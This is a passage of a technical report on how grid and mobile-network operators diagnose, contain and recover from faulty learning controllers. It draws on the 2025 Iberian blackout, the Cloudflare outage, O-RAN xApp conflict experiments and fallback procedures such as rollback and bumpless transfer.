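- **The sensitivity has risen, and the previous version acts more gently.** Undoing either change would stop the oscillation, so whichever one the operator undid first would look like the only cause. Running all four combinations in a simulator would show that both contributed.
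- **Every test looks normal, but the voltage still swings.** The source may be elsewhere. *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022) simulates a feeder on which some inverters with unstable settings make the voltage oscillate. The operator can briefly hold this inverter's output constant. If the swings continue, something else is driving them.
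- **The sensor and meter disagree, and no packet records exist.** Engineers cannot tell a failed sensor from falsified data without inspecting the sensor and its communications link.

### The records this requires

These tests depend on records that the operator must start keeping before anything goes wrong:

- the inputs exactly as the controller received them, and the original field measurements
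- the action the controller proposed, the action the equipment carried out, and any override by a safety filter or a person
- the model version in control at each moment, and the time of every update
- the training data behind each version, with the settings and any random starting values
- switching, repairs and software changes elsewhere on the network

Engineers need to record the controller's proposal and the final action separately. Otherwise, a replay of a sound controller would not match the record whenever the filter had intervened, and engineers might look for a nonexistent software defect.

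Saving every version can take a lot of space. A network with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a controller that updates every minute would produce about 5.8 gigabytes a day. The operator could instead save one version a day and rebuild the others from the training data. Ladkin notes that researchers have found networks whose decisions depend on the order of their training data, so the operator must keep the data in its original order. A saved fingerprint of each version will show whether the rebuilt copy is exact.

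Missing records can be worse than inaccurate clocks. Ahsan and colleagues compare the order of events, so moderate clock errors rarely affect their results, but a lost field or network record can hide the pattern that identifies the cause. Diagnosing the oscillating feeder requires more accurate timing, because engineers must match each voltage swing to the action before it. Operators should also keep copies of the records where neither the controller nor an intruder on its computer can alter them.

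### When the hazard will arrive before the diagnosis

When the current version runs on the new layout, each swing is 12 per cent larger than the last. If the inverter has enough range, a swing of 0.5 per cent will reach 5 per cent in 21 steps. For a controller that acts every two seconds, that is 42 seconds, which is too little time to complete the tests above.

Operators then need an action that is safe for as many of the possible causes as possible. Restoring the previous version would stop this oscillation, but it would not help with a faulty sensor. A gentler baseline controller would cope with a larger change in the network, but it too might use the faulty sensor. Holding the inverter at a fixed output works for a sensor fault, a changed network or a bad update, because the output no longer depends on measurements or the model. The voltage would then drift with sunshine and demand, so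 this works for only minutes or hours, depending on the weather.

In Florida, the operators spent 18 minutes looking for the cause. The plant's superintendent then shut the turbine down without finding it, and the oscillation stopped. Grid operators did not confirm the source until several hours later. During the oscillation, other plants had taken generators off automatic control, which did not stop the swings. NERC recommends that designers consider having such a turbine trip automatically if the alarm persists for a short time, so that operators would not need to diagnose the problem first.

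A quick intervention can destroy evidence, especially if the controller keeps learning afterwards. The handover should automatically stop the controller's learning and save its current weights, recent inputs and pending actions. If there is time, operators should also make changes one by one. If they restore the previous version and reverse the transfer in the same minute, the feeder will settle, but they won't know which change fixed the problem.

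## When does a local fault become a systemic failure?

A local fault stays within the part of the network that engineers designed to absorb it, while a systemic failure spans many parts because their failures share a cause, the parts trigger one another, or they react together.

The size of the first fault is a poor guide to whether it will stay local or become systemic. A power station of more than 1,000 megawatts can trip without any customer losing supply, because the grid holds reserves for that loss. But the first large trip in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 removed 355 megawatts, about 1.4 per cent of Spain's demand, and within half a minute the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal had collapsed. An error that is harmless at one site can also be serious if it occurs at every site at once. If a faulty update made a million home batteries each draw 1 kilowatt too much while charging,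 few households would notice, but demand would jump by 1,000 megawatts.

The main cases below come from live operation, but none began with a bad decision by a learning controller. The evidence on interacting controllers comes from radio testbeds, and the tests of cascade prediction are simulations.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators contain faults by following the N-1 rule, which requires a network to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator.

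Suppose three lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, deliver 240 megawatts to a city. Each carries 80, so every reading looks normal. If one line trips, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they overload and trip too. If the city needed only 200 megawatts, the two remaining lines would each carry exactly their rated load, and the fault would stay isolated. The operator would then have to reduce the load or find another route, because the network could not survive a second loss.

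The rule assumes that operators have time to make this adjustment, but in Spain the second group of trips came 19 seconds after the first. The usual software for checking the rule also checks only some of what can go wrong. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, point out that it calculates steady flows and transmission voltages after each loss on a list. It leaves out the settings of overvoltage relays inside power plants, which disconnect the plant if its voltage gets too high.

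An N-1 contingency list normally contains equipment, not software versions. An operator of learning controllers could add the case where one controller drives its equipment to the worst output its safety filter allows, and the case where every controller running the same version does so at once. If the network survives the first case but not the second, a faulty update could cause a systemic failure even though a fault at one site would not.

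### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often install two controllers so that one can take over if the other fails. How much this helps depends on β, the share of failures that have a common cause and therefore affect both. If each controller fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers shared failures and the squared term covers coincidences. The table assumes that each controller fails once in 1,000 demands.

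| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controllers both fail | Three controllers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000,000,000 |
| One tenth | About once in 10,000 | About once in 10,000 |
| All, as with a faulty shared update | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a third controller reduces the chance of a total failure by less than 1 per cent. Halving that share would cut the chance by about half, so the operator gains more by making the two controllers different than by adding another of the same kind. Giving them different weights is not enough, because they may still share training data, a sensor, an update rule or a supplier.

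An average failure rate does not show whether failures share a cause. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sites and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. The average is one failure a day whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, ten or more sites fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 sites fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

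The model treats β as constant, although a shared update can raise it suddenly. It assumes that a common cause disables every copy, but a bad update might matter only on feeders with many solar panels. It also covers only controllers that fail to do their job, and leaves out how a controller's wrong actions affect the rest of the network.

### Failures that trigger further failures

In a cascade, each failure can cause others. If each one causes λ further failures on average, an initial failure leads to λ more, those lead to λ² more, and so on. For λ below 1, the expected total is

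1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The expected total number of failures is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. The total rises faster as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

Cascades also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption for counts of random events, 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others when λ is 0.9. The standard deviation of the total number of failures is then 30, three times the average. Even when λ is 1.5, and a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail, 42 per cent of cascades stop on their own. A network that has withstood a few faults may therefore still have a λ above 1.

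This model leaves out timing, location and the operator's response. Its most serious simplification is to hold λ constant, because real failures use up safety margins and make the next failure more likely.

Albustami and Taha's model of overvoltage cascades includes each relay's margin, which is the gap between the voltage it measures and the voltage at which it trips. Each time another plant disconnects, the voltage rises and the margin shrinks, and the relay trips when no margin is left. Suppose the loss of any neighbouring plant uses 60 per cent of a plant's initial margin. The plant stays connected when one neighbour trips, so the fault looks isolated, but the plant trips when a second neighbour does.

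In simulations of four standard grids, 55 of 185 initial events tripped at least one further plant within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless events. It certified 122 events as safe, and none of these caused a further trip in that time. It was much less accurate at predicting how far a cascade would go, and usually predicted too many trips in the later rounds.

The simulations also show that the plants' control rules affect whether a fault stays isolated. The plants first ran with a fixed power factor, so their reactive power changed with their output, regardless of the voltage. In three of the grids, the worst predicted events tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants. When the plants adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage, the same events tripped 2, 0 and 1.

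### Controllers that react together

Controllers can cause a systemic failure even when none of them is faulty, if they all respond to the same signal. If 1,000 batteries of 1 megawatt each start charging when the electricity price falls below the same threshold, demand rises by 1,000 megawatts at once. Controllers trained separately on the same price history could each learn that threshold without anyone programming it in.

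Controllers can also react to one another, and the best experiments on this come from mobile networks. The O-RAN Alliance divides conflicts between applications into three kinds. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same part of the network. For example, *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* describes how one application can tilt an antenna to improve coverage and disrupt another that manages handovers. The third kind is an implicit conflict, which engineers may discover only from its effects.

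In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) created a direct conflict between two xApps on a testbed with real radio transmission. Both xApps divided a base station's capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group, each issuing new settings every 10 seconds. One favoured the priority group according to its share of the phones, and the other always split the capacity equally.

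With one phone in each group, both xApps' formulas give a 50:50 split, so a test with two phones would not have revealed the conflict. When a third phone joined the priority group, one formula gave that group 58 per cent of the capacity while the other still gave it 50. Download speeds became unstable for every phone, and in one run a phone's speed swung between about 10 and 24 megabits a second.

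Sultana and colleagues then added software that detected the conflict and always rejected the equal-split command, which meant ignoring one of the applications whenever they disagreed. Over ten runs with this software and ten without, it cut the average variation in speed by 78 per cent. Average speed rose by only 6 per cent, so an operator who tracked average speed could easily have missed the conflict.

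Applications can also conflict when they work at different levels. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran one application that divided a cell's capacity among three groups of users and another that guaranteed capacity to individual phones. In 17 minutes, their detector logged 147 guarantees larger than the allocation for the phone's group, 49 cases where the guarantees added up to more than the cell's capacity, and 11 episodes in which allocations kept changing back and forth.

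The first two figures are a poor guide to how often such conflicts would occur in practice. Sinha and colleagues guaranteed 40 per cent of the cell to one phone in each group, or 120 per cent in total, but no group could receive more than 39 per cent, so the guarantees could never be met. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the counts depend mostly on how long the experiment ran. The experiment does show that a conflict can arise solely from the combination of applications. The application that divided the cell never allocated more than 100 per cent, so it would have passed if tested alone against that limit.

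Both experiments used fixed rules. Learning makes the problem harder because each controller's plant includes the other controllers, whose behaviour changes when they update. The published work covered here includes no comparable experiment with learning voltage regulators, but a calculation shows what could happen.

Suppose three regulators control the voltage at the same point on a feeder. Each learned its effect on the voltage while the other two were out of service, and each is set to remove the whole deviation in one step. When all three are running, their combined correction is three times what is needed, so the voltage overshoots and the swings grow, as with the 100 inverters in the earlier rollout example. Each swing is twice as large as the last, so if the regulators act every two seconds, a deviation of 0.1 per cent grows to more than 5 per cent in 12 seconds.

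If the regulators relearned after every step, each would measure a voltage change three times as large as expected and cut its action to a third. Together they would then remove the deviation exactly. But each would have learned a value three times too high for its own equipment. If the other two went out of service again, the remaining one would correct only a third of any deviation until it relearned. Relearning after every step prevents the instability in this example, but overnight learning would come far too late to do so.

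Engineers can look for conflicts before deployment. The *PACIFISTA* (2024) framework, which its developers tried on a real O-RAN testbed, predicts which applications can safely run together. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that PACIFISTA runs applications in a sandbox, builds statistical profiles of the settings they choose and the resulting performance, and compares those profiles. The thesis also mentions training AI applications as a team to make conflicts less common.

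For a learning controller, a profile is valid only for the version that engineers tested. It may not hold even for a frozen version, because *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) notes that the effect of the same conflict can vary greatly with operating conditions. The approval process for each update would have to include the profiles, and engineers would need to test combinations of versions. Five applications with three possible versions each give 243 combinations.

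### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout cut power to more than 50 million people, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. In the sequence below, high voltage disconnected generators, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

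| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates twice; operators connect lines and reduce exports | Voltages rise |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW | They absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | The grid loses 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | The grid loses 727 MW |
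| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | The grid loses 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Frequency falls and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip | Only a direct-current link to France remains |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops | The collapse is complete |

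The response to the oscillations made the grid more vulnerable, though the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout. Operators connected more lines and reduced exports, which left each line more lightly loaded. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the investigators' briefing, states that about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

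The renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules required, so the amount of reactive power they absorbed depended on their output. Absorbing reactive power had held the voltage down. When their output fell, they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Some conventional power stations also gave less voltage support than the rules required.

The Granada transformer tripped while the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. Albustami and Taha explain that a relay may measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer. If the transformer is still set for an earlier, lower grid voltage, the voltage at the relay can reach the relay's limit while the transmission voltage is still acceptable.

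Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected earlier than they should have. Small rooftop solar systems also tripped on high voltage, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them.

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves to cover a loss of 3 gigawatts, so the lost power alone does not explain the collapse. The automatic defence was designed for a shortage of power. It disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as intended, but disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

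ENTSO-E describes the blackout as "a local issue that escalated very quickly", and it involved all three routes to systemic failure. Many plants shared the fixed-power-factor rule, each trip made others more likely, and rooftop systems reacted to the same high voltage.

The blackout reached 3 on the European incident scale, which runs from 0 to 3, but its beginning looked ordinary. The final report, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), rates the first transformer trip at 0. The oscillations did not count as violations. Neither did the high voltage in Spain, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

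EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical of the grid operator. It reports more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and points out that such rapid switching can outpace the software operators use to check the grid, which typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes. It also describes the measures against the oscillations as relatively ineffective, whereas ENTSO-E says they worked. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of Spain's power stations, paid for the review, so they had an interest in who was blamed. The point about switching still holds, and it applies to learning controllers too, because a model fitted to the network early that morning could have been out of date by noon.

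ENTSO-E's summary of the blackout's root causes does not mention a learning controller, and the final report gives no evidence on whether learning controllers would have made things better or worse. The blackout shows that equipment following fixed rules can cause a systemic failure. It also shows how little time a controller may have to prevent one, since the final report found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds. The investigators' simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power, which ordinary automatic equipment can provide, could have prevented the cascade.

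### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Machine learning was more directly involved in the Cloudflare outage. Cloudflare (2025) describes a model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

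At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the model's feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it also returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and Cloudflare's traffic software had room for 200. The bad file contained more, and the newer version of the software crashed when loading it. Visitors to many websites got error pages.

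The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many real people. In a controller, such a failure could be worse than a crash, because the software still produces an output and a simple check that it is running would miss the fault.

Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not stop the distribution of new files until 14:24. The system had been due to send out about 34 more in that time. Engineers restored a good file by 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

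The engineers rolled out the database update in stages, but the file it produced spread across the whole network within minutes, so the staging did not contain the fault. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the outage from outside Cloudflare, confirms that a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitored were returning errors within minutes.

The shared fault then spread through dependencies. Most customers could not log in to their control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much computing power recording the errors that they slowed other traffic. After engineers restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for about 50 minutes.

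Cloudflare's outage involved machine learning, but it happened because ordinary software failed on a data file that was too large, not because the model had learned something wrong. The outage is good evidence that frequent automatic updates can spread a fault faster than people can diagnose it, even when nobody thinks of the file as a new version of the model. It is not evidence of how a bad learned policy would behave or how a physical network would respond. Cloudflare restored most traffic by replacing a file and restarting software, while restoring power in Spain and Portugal meant restarting power stations and rebuilding the grid in sections.

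### Sudden losses of data-centre load

A sudden loss of demand can disturb a grid as much as a power station tripping. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about data centres and other large computing loads. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports that more than 1,000 megawatts of this load has disconnected within seconds more than once. According to Utility Dive, such losses have occurred on the eastern US and Texas grids since 2022.

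NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the reductions as "customer-initiated" and says they leave little or no room for a real-time response. A draft of the alert (NERC, 2026) adds that planning studies had not predicted the losses. An N-1 study, which removes one element at a time, could miss an event in which many computers or sites respond to the same disturbance.

Some of these sites train AI models, but NERC does not attribute the losses to learning controllers. The losses show that equipment protecting its own site can endanger the grid when much of it disconnects at once, but not whether a learned controller would be more or less likely to disconnect.

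### Signs an operator can check live

Operators can use five signs to judge whether a fault is likely to stay isolated.

| Sign | Suggests an isolated fault | Suggests a systemic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | No more than chance would produce | Many more than usual |
| Shared version | Affected sites have little in common | They share a model, data file, setting or supplier |
| Timing | Faults start at unrelated times | They start together, in quick succession or at regular intervals |
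| Rate of spread | Each round is smaller than the last | Rounds grow or come faster |
| Remaining margin | Neighbours could absorb another loss | One more loss would push a neighbour past its limit |

To tell whether the number of failed sites points to a systemic failure, the operator has to know how many failures are normal. In a network of 1,000 sites that averages one independent failure a day, six or more would fail on the same day by chance about once in four and a half years. Six sites are under 1 per cent of the network, so an alarm set to go off when a tenth of the sites had failed would come much too late.

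Failures at several sites may have a common cause if those sites all run the same version. If a version is installed at 30 per cent of sites and has nothing to do with the failures, the chance that eight failed sites all run it is about 1 in 15,000. Operators can check this within seconds if they keep an up-to-date list of what each site runs. The list needs to include data files and protection settings, since the model version alone would not have revealed the cause at Cloudflare.

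Faults that start together suggest a shared cause or a common signal, while faults that follow one another suggest a cascade. If faults recur at regular intervals, the interval can help identify the process behind them. Cloudflare's network could change state only when a new file arrived, every five minutes, and the conflicting xApps issued new settings every 10 seconds. Clocks at different sites have to agree closely enough to show the order of events, and in Spain they had to agree to within a fraction of a second.

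An operator can track how fast a fault is spreading by comparing the number of new failures in each round with the number in the round before. If the ratio stays at 1 or above, the cascade is not dying out. In Spain, the three main groups of trips removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, and the gap between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one. By the time anyone could have calculated the second ratio, the grid was already losing synchronism. This ratio is more useful for faults that spread over minutes or hours, such as a bad update moving through a mobile network.

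**Remaining margin** is the only one of the five that can give a warning before the first fault. In a stressed simulation of a 2,000-bus grid, Albustami and Taha's method found dangerous events while every plant was still connected. Checking 74 possible events took 220 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat throughout the day but too slow to use during a collapse.

The calculation needs data that many grid operators don't have. When Albustami and Taha gave the method only transmission-side measurements, it could not establish a safe margin for 98 per cent of the plants. Even with measurements from inside the plants, an uncertainty of 1 per cent of nominal voltage in the relay settings meant that it could certify almost no events as safe in three of the four standard grids. A utility that wants this warning must first collect relay settings and plant-side voltages. For learning controllers,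 it would also need to know how much further each one could move its equipment, because a controller at its limit cannot help absorb the next fault.

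## What should operators do once the controller misbehaves?

Operators usually have to act before they know what is wrong, so they should choose the mildest response that will stop the harm in time. They have six main options, from stopping the controller's learning to disconnecting part of the network. The evidence on these options comes mostly from calculations, mobile-network specifications and recommendations to utilities. None of it records an operator using them on a learning controller, in live service or in an exercise.

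### Six responses, mildest first

The times in the table are rough estimates for a voltage controller on a feeder.

| Response | When to use it | Time needed | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop learning but keep the current policy | Parameters are drifting or the data looks wrong, but the actions are still acceptable | Seconds | Leaves existing errors in place |
| Narrow the permitted actions | The controller acts too strongly | Seconds | Leaves too little control for a large disturbance |
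| Roll back | The trouble began with an update | Seconds if the old version is on site | Brings back old faults, or a version that no longer suits the network |
| Fall back to the baseline controller | No learned version is trustworthy | One control step, or a minute or two for a gradual handover | A jump in output, and less efficient control |
| Go manual | The baseline controller is failing too | Minutes to hours | Slow reactions, and too few staff for many sites |
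| Isolate part of the network | People or equipment are in danger, or the fault is spreading | Under a second by relay, minutes by planned switching | Cuts off customers and may overload neighbours |

Operators need not work through these in order. On the oscillating feeder described earlier, they had 42 seconds before the swings reached 5 per cent, which might justify switching straight to the baseline controller.

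Stopping learning would not have ended that oscillation, because the controller would have kept its excessive response. It would still have prevented the controller from training on the oscillation. 3GPP's management specification for AI, published by the European standards body ETSI in October 2025, describes this state for reinforcement learning, where online training stops in a live network but the part of the software that chooses actions keeps running. This is only a possible design, because the current release does not support online reinforcement learning. The specification says operators should be able to suspend, restart or cancel ordinary model updates.

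Operators can limit the harm by narrowing the controller's permitted actions while engineers look for the cause. On the oscillating feeder, each unit of reactive power moved the voltage by 7 per cent. Confining the inverter to 0.1 units either side of its average output would have limited the voltage swings to 0.7 per cent either side. But the feeder would have kept oscillating, and the controller could not have corrected a larger disturbance.

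A rollback works only if the older version suits the network as it is now. ETSI calls for a register of each model's version, date and intended environment, so that an operator can recall the version that best fits a sudden change. Operators should stop the controller's learning before rolling back, or the restored version may learn the same error again from the same data.

Some models also have to be restored in pairs. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) describes a planned 3GPP feature in which a model on the phone compresses radio measurements and another at the base station reconstructs them. If an operator restored an old version of only one model, the base station might reconstruct the measurements wrongly.

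Huang and colleagues also describe how a network can respond when a phone poorly predicts changes in its radio channel. The phone scores its predictions against later measurements. If the score stays too low for a set number of checks, the phone adds a one-bit warning to its report. The network can then send a small update, restore an earlier model or return immediately to ordinary channel reports. The update is only a few kilobytes and keeps the feature running, but it relies on recent data, so it is a poor choice if that data may be wrong.

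Manual control needs the most people. If each feeder needs a two-minute adjustment every half hour, one person can run 15 feeders, and 1,000 feeders need 67 people. The effect of losing automation also depends on which tool is lost. Stewart and colleagues expect that a utility could probably locate faults by hand, but that losing its outage management system could leave customers without power for longer.

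Utilities already isolate parts of the grid when leaving the power on would be more dangerous. Stewart and colleagues cite Californian utilities that cut power in high winds to keep their lines from starting wildfires. In another case, operators cut the supply after someone climbed onto a live transformer. A misbehaving controller could justify the same step if it put people in danger. In a mobile network, isolating a cell moves its phones onto neighbouring cells, so the operator should first check that those cells have spare capacity.

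### How mobile networks switch a model off

Mobile standards have separate terms for some of these steps. 3GPP's draft study *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023) distinguishes deactivation, which disables a model for a particular feature, from switching, which deactivates one model and activates another. Fallback means returning to conventional operation without AI.

Who decides what to do depends on where the model runs. Under 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, a phone reports when an active AI function stops being suitable but does not switch it off. The base station "should" then deactivate or release the function. In 3GPP documents, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. This arrangement presumably keeps the phone and the base station consistent, but the unsuitable function stays active until the base station acts. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025),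 a draft of these rules, applies them to choosing radio beams and predicting channels.

According to 3GPP, if the model runs on the network side, the base station monitors it and does not send its own decisions to the phone.

A base station might not control which model a phone uses. Ericsson's *Solving standardization challenges in AI driven networks* explains that a phone can have several models for one feature and switch between them as conditions change, while the base station turns the whole feature on or off. An operator who suspects one of those models can disable the feature, but might not be able to restore a particular version or find out later which one was running.

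When a model in a live network underperforms, ETSI's specification lets the operator either run the network without it or replace it with an earlier model that performed better. Either change should happen without interrupting service. The specification does not cover how to load a model, so operators need to ask their suppliers how long a replacement takes.

ETSI also lists fallbacks for a reinforcement-learning agent that behaves unexpectedly. The operator can switch to another method, return to the last time step or end the learning process. Returning to the last time step might restore an antenna's previous tilt, but it would not reconnect calls that had already dropped.

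### Why switching off can cause harm

Stewart and colleagues recommend that every AI system have an off-switch and that the grid return smoothly to manual or traditional control. A smooth return takes preparation, because a sudden handover can itself push the plant outside its limits.

Suppose a learning controller has an inverter absorbing 0.6 units of reactive power, and the feeder's voltage is 1.03 times nominal. The baseline controller calculates its output as

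*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the present voltage error, *K* is a fixed gain and *I* is a correction built up from past errors. The baseline has been idle, so *I* is zero, and *Ke* comes to only 0.1 units. At the moment of handover the inverter absorbs 0.5 units less. If each unit changes the voltage by 0.05, the voltage jumps to 1.055, above the limit of 1.05.

For a smooth handover, known as bumpless transfer, engineers set *I* to 0.5 at the moment of the switch. The baseline then starts at 0.6 units, where the learning controller left off, and adjusts from there. If the baseline has no built-up term, the operator can instead move the output from 0.6 to 0.1 in 50 steps. Each step changes the voltage by 0.05 per cent, and at two seconds a step the handover takes 100 seconds, which gives tap changers time to compensate.

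A smooth handover starts from the learning controller's last output, so it is a mistake if that output is dangerous. For example, if the controller has been supplying reactive power on a feeder whose voltage is already too high, the operator should accept a sudden change in output.

The baseline may also be out of date. Suppose engineers set it years ago to correct three quarters of any voltage deviation. If the feeder has since become 40 per cent more sensitive, as in the earlier example, the baseline corrects 105 per cent and causes an oscillation of its own. Engineers therefore need to retest the baseline whenever the network changes, even if they have not used it for years.

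Operators can also be out of practice, since a crew might face a real handover only once a decade. They will cope better if the screen already shows the controller's last actions and current output when they take over.

Stewart and colleagues also list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the risks of AI. Switching off many controllers at once can have the same effect. If 1,000 batteries are each supplying 1 megawatt and their baseline setting is zero, reverting them all to baseline at once removes 1,000 megawatts. Reverting 50 batteries a minute spreads the loss over 20 minutes, which gives other power stations time to replace it. If communications have failed, each battery can instead wait a random time of up to 20 minutes before reverting, so that about 50 revert each minute, and seldom more than 70.

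Staggering can also prolong the problem. In the earlier example of 100 inverters on one feeder, the voltage swings grew when 71 or more ran the new version. If all 100 are running it, the swings will keep growing until at least 30 have reverted. The operator should therefore revert all the inverters on a feeder together, then move on to the next feeder. This ends the instability on each feeder quickly and limits the effect on the wider grid.

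### Responding to a local or a systemic fault

If the fault is isolated, operators should act at the affected site and keep the rest of the network running. If they suspect a systemic failure, they should act across the network, even at sites that still look healthy.

| Decision | Isolated fault | Suspected systemic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Stop them at the affected site | Stop them everywhere, but keep a separate way to send repairs |
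| Controllers | Use the mildest adequate response at that site | Stop learning everywhere, and revert sites with the suspect version in groups |
| Reserves | Check that neighbours could absorb the loss of the site | Bring reserves into service and postpone maintenance |
| Communication | Tell the control room and the supplier | Tell other operators which version is suspect and when sites will revert |

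An operator should tell other operators when its controller misbehaves, because neighbouring networks may run the same supplier's software. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that grid operators' decisions can be misaligned when only some of them have AI assistance. A partial reversion could create the same mixture, so operators should agree on its timing where their networks meet.

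A measure that preserves one margin can reduce another. Before the Iberian blackout, operators connected lines and cut exports to damp power oscillations, but these steps also raised the voltage. An operator who is unsure of the cause should check each measure against both high and low voltage before using it.

Grid operators already plan for losing their tools. NERC's standard on control centres allows at most two hours to bring backup functions into full operation and requires a yearly test. But a misbehaving controller may still be sending commands, so a backup plan for learning controllers must also specify how to stop those commands.

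After a blackout, operators restore the grid in sections. They draw power from a neighbouring grid or start power stations that need no outside supply, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that the frequency stays stable. Spain and Portugal used both sources in 2025. A half-restored grid responds very differently from the one a controller trained on, so operators should generally keep learning controllers off until the network is back to normal.

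### The cost of choosing wrongly

Operators who treat a systemic failure as a local fault may repair one site while the same update reaches a hundred others. Cloudflare's engineers took nearly three hours after the first automated alert to stop sending out new files.

If operators treat a local fault as systemic, they give up the benefits of healthy controllers and may cause a disturbance by reverting them. They may also delay an update that some sites need.

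A simple rule for weighing the two errors is to take a precaution when the probability of a systemic failure is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of missing a systemic failure. Suppose missing one would cost $2 million. If a needless halt to all updates costs $20,000, the operator should halt them once the probability passes 1 per cent. If needlessly reverting every site costs $500,000, the threshold for reverting is 20 per cent. Operators can therefore stop updates on a slight suspicion and wait for better evidence before they revert every site.

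The better choice also depends on what the controller does. For autonomous grid control, Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of AI problems in their highest category but those of going without AI as only moderate, which favours an early fallback. For fault detection, they rate the consequences of going without AI as high, because outages could grow and dangerous conditions could last longer. So it may be better to keep a doubtful fault detector running while a person checks its results. These ratings are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the severity of an AI problem varies from one utility to another.

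### Practising before an incident

NERC requires the organisations that oversee the grid across large regions to run two restoration drills a year. Utilities could add a misbehaving controller to these drills. Stewart and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the AI classified a major fault as normal or failed to forecast a peak in demand. Both are good scenarios because the software would appear to be working.

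A useful drill measures how long staff take to turn off the controller's learning, identify every site running the suspect version and hand control of one site to its baseline. It should also test a failed fallback, such as a baseline that oscillates or a rollback server that nobody can reach. Staff could also use the drill to set a time limit for diagnosis, after which they must fall back, to avoid a search as long as the 18-minute one in Florida.

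Staff can practise most of this on a simulator, but a simulator will not reveal a badly wired switch or an out-of-date baseline at a real site. Operators can test for those by handing over one feeder at a time during a quiet period, with a second person ready to reverse the change.

### When learning can restart

Engineers can start from the version and records they saved at the handover. ETSI says that operators should also be able to obtain a model's inference history, which records its outputs and the conditions at the time, such as traffic and weather. Engineers can use that history to check whether the model had made the same mistake before without anyone noticing. If the model runs on a phone, the operator may also need the manufacturer's help to identify the version.

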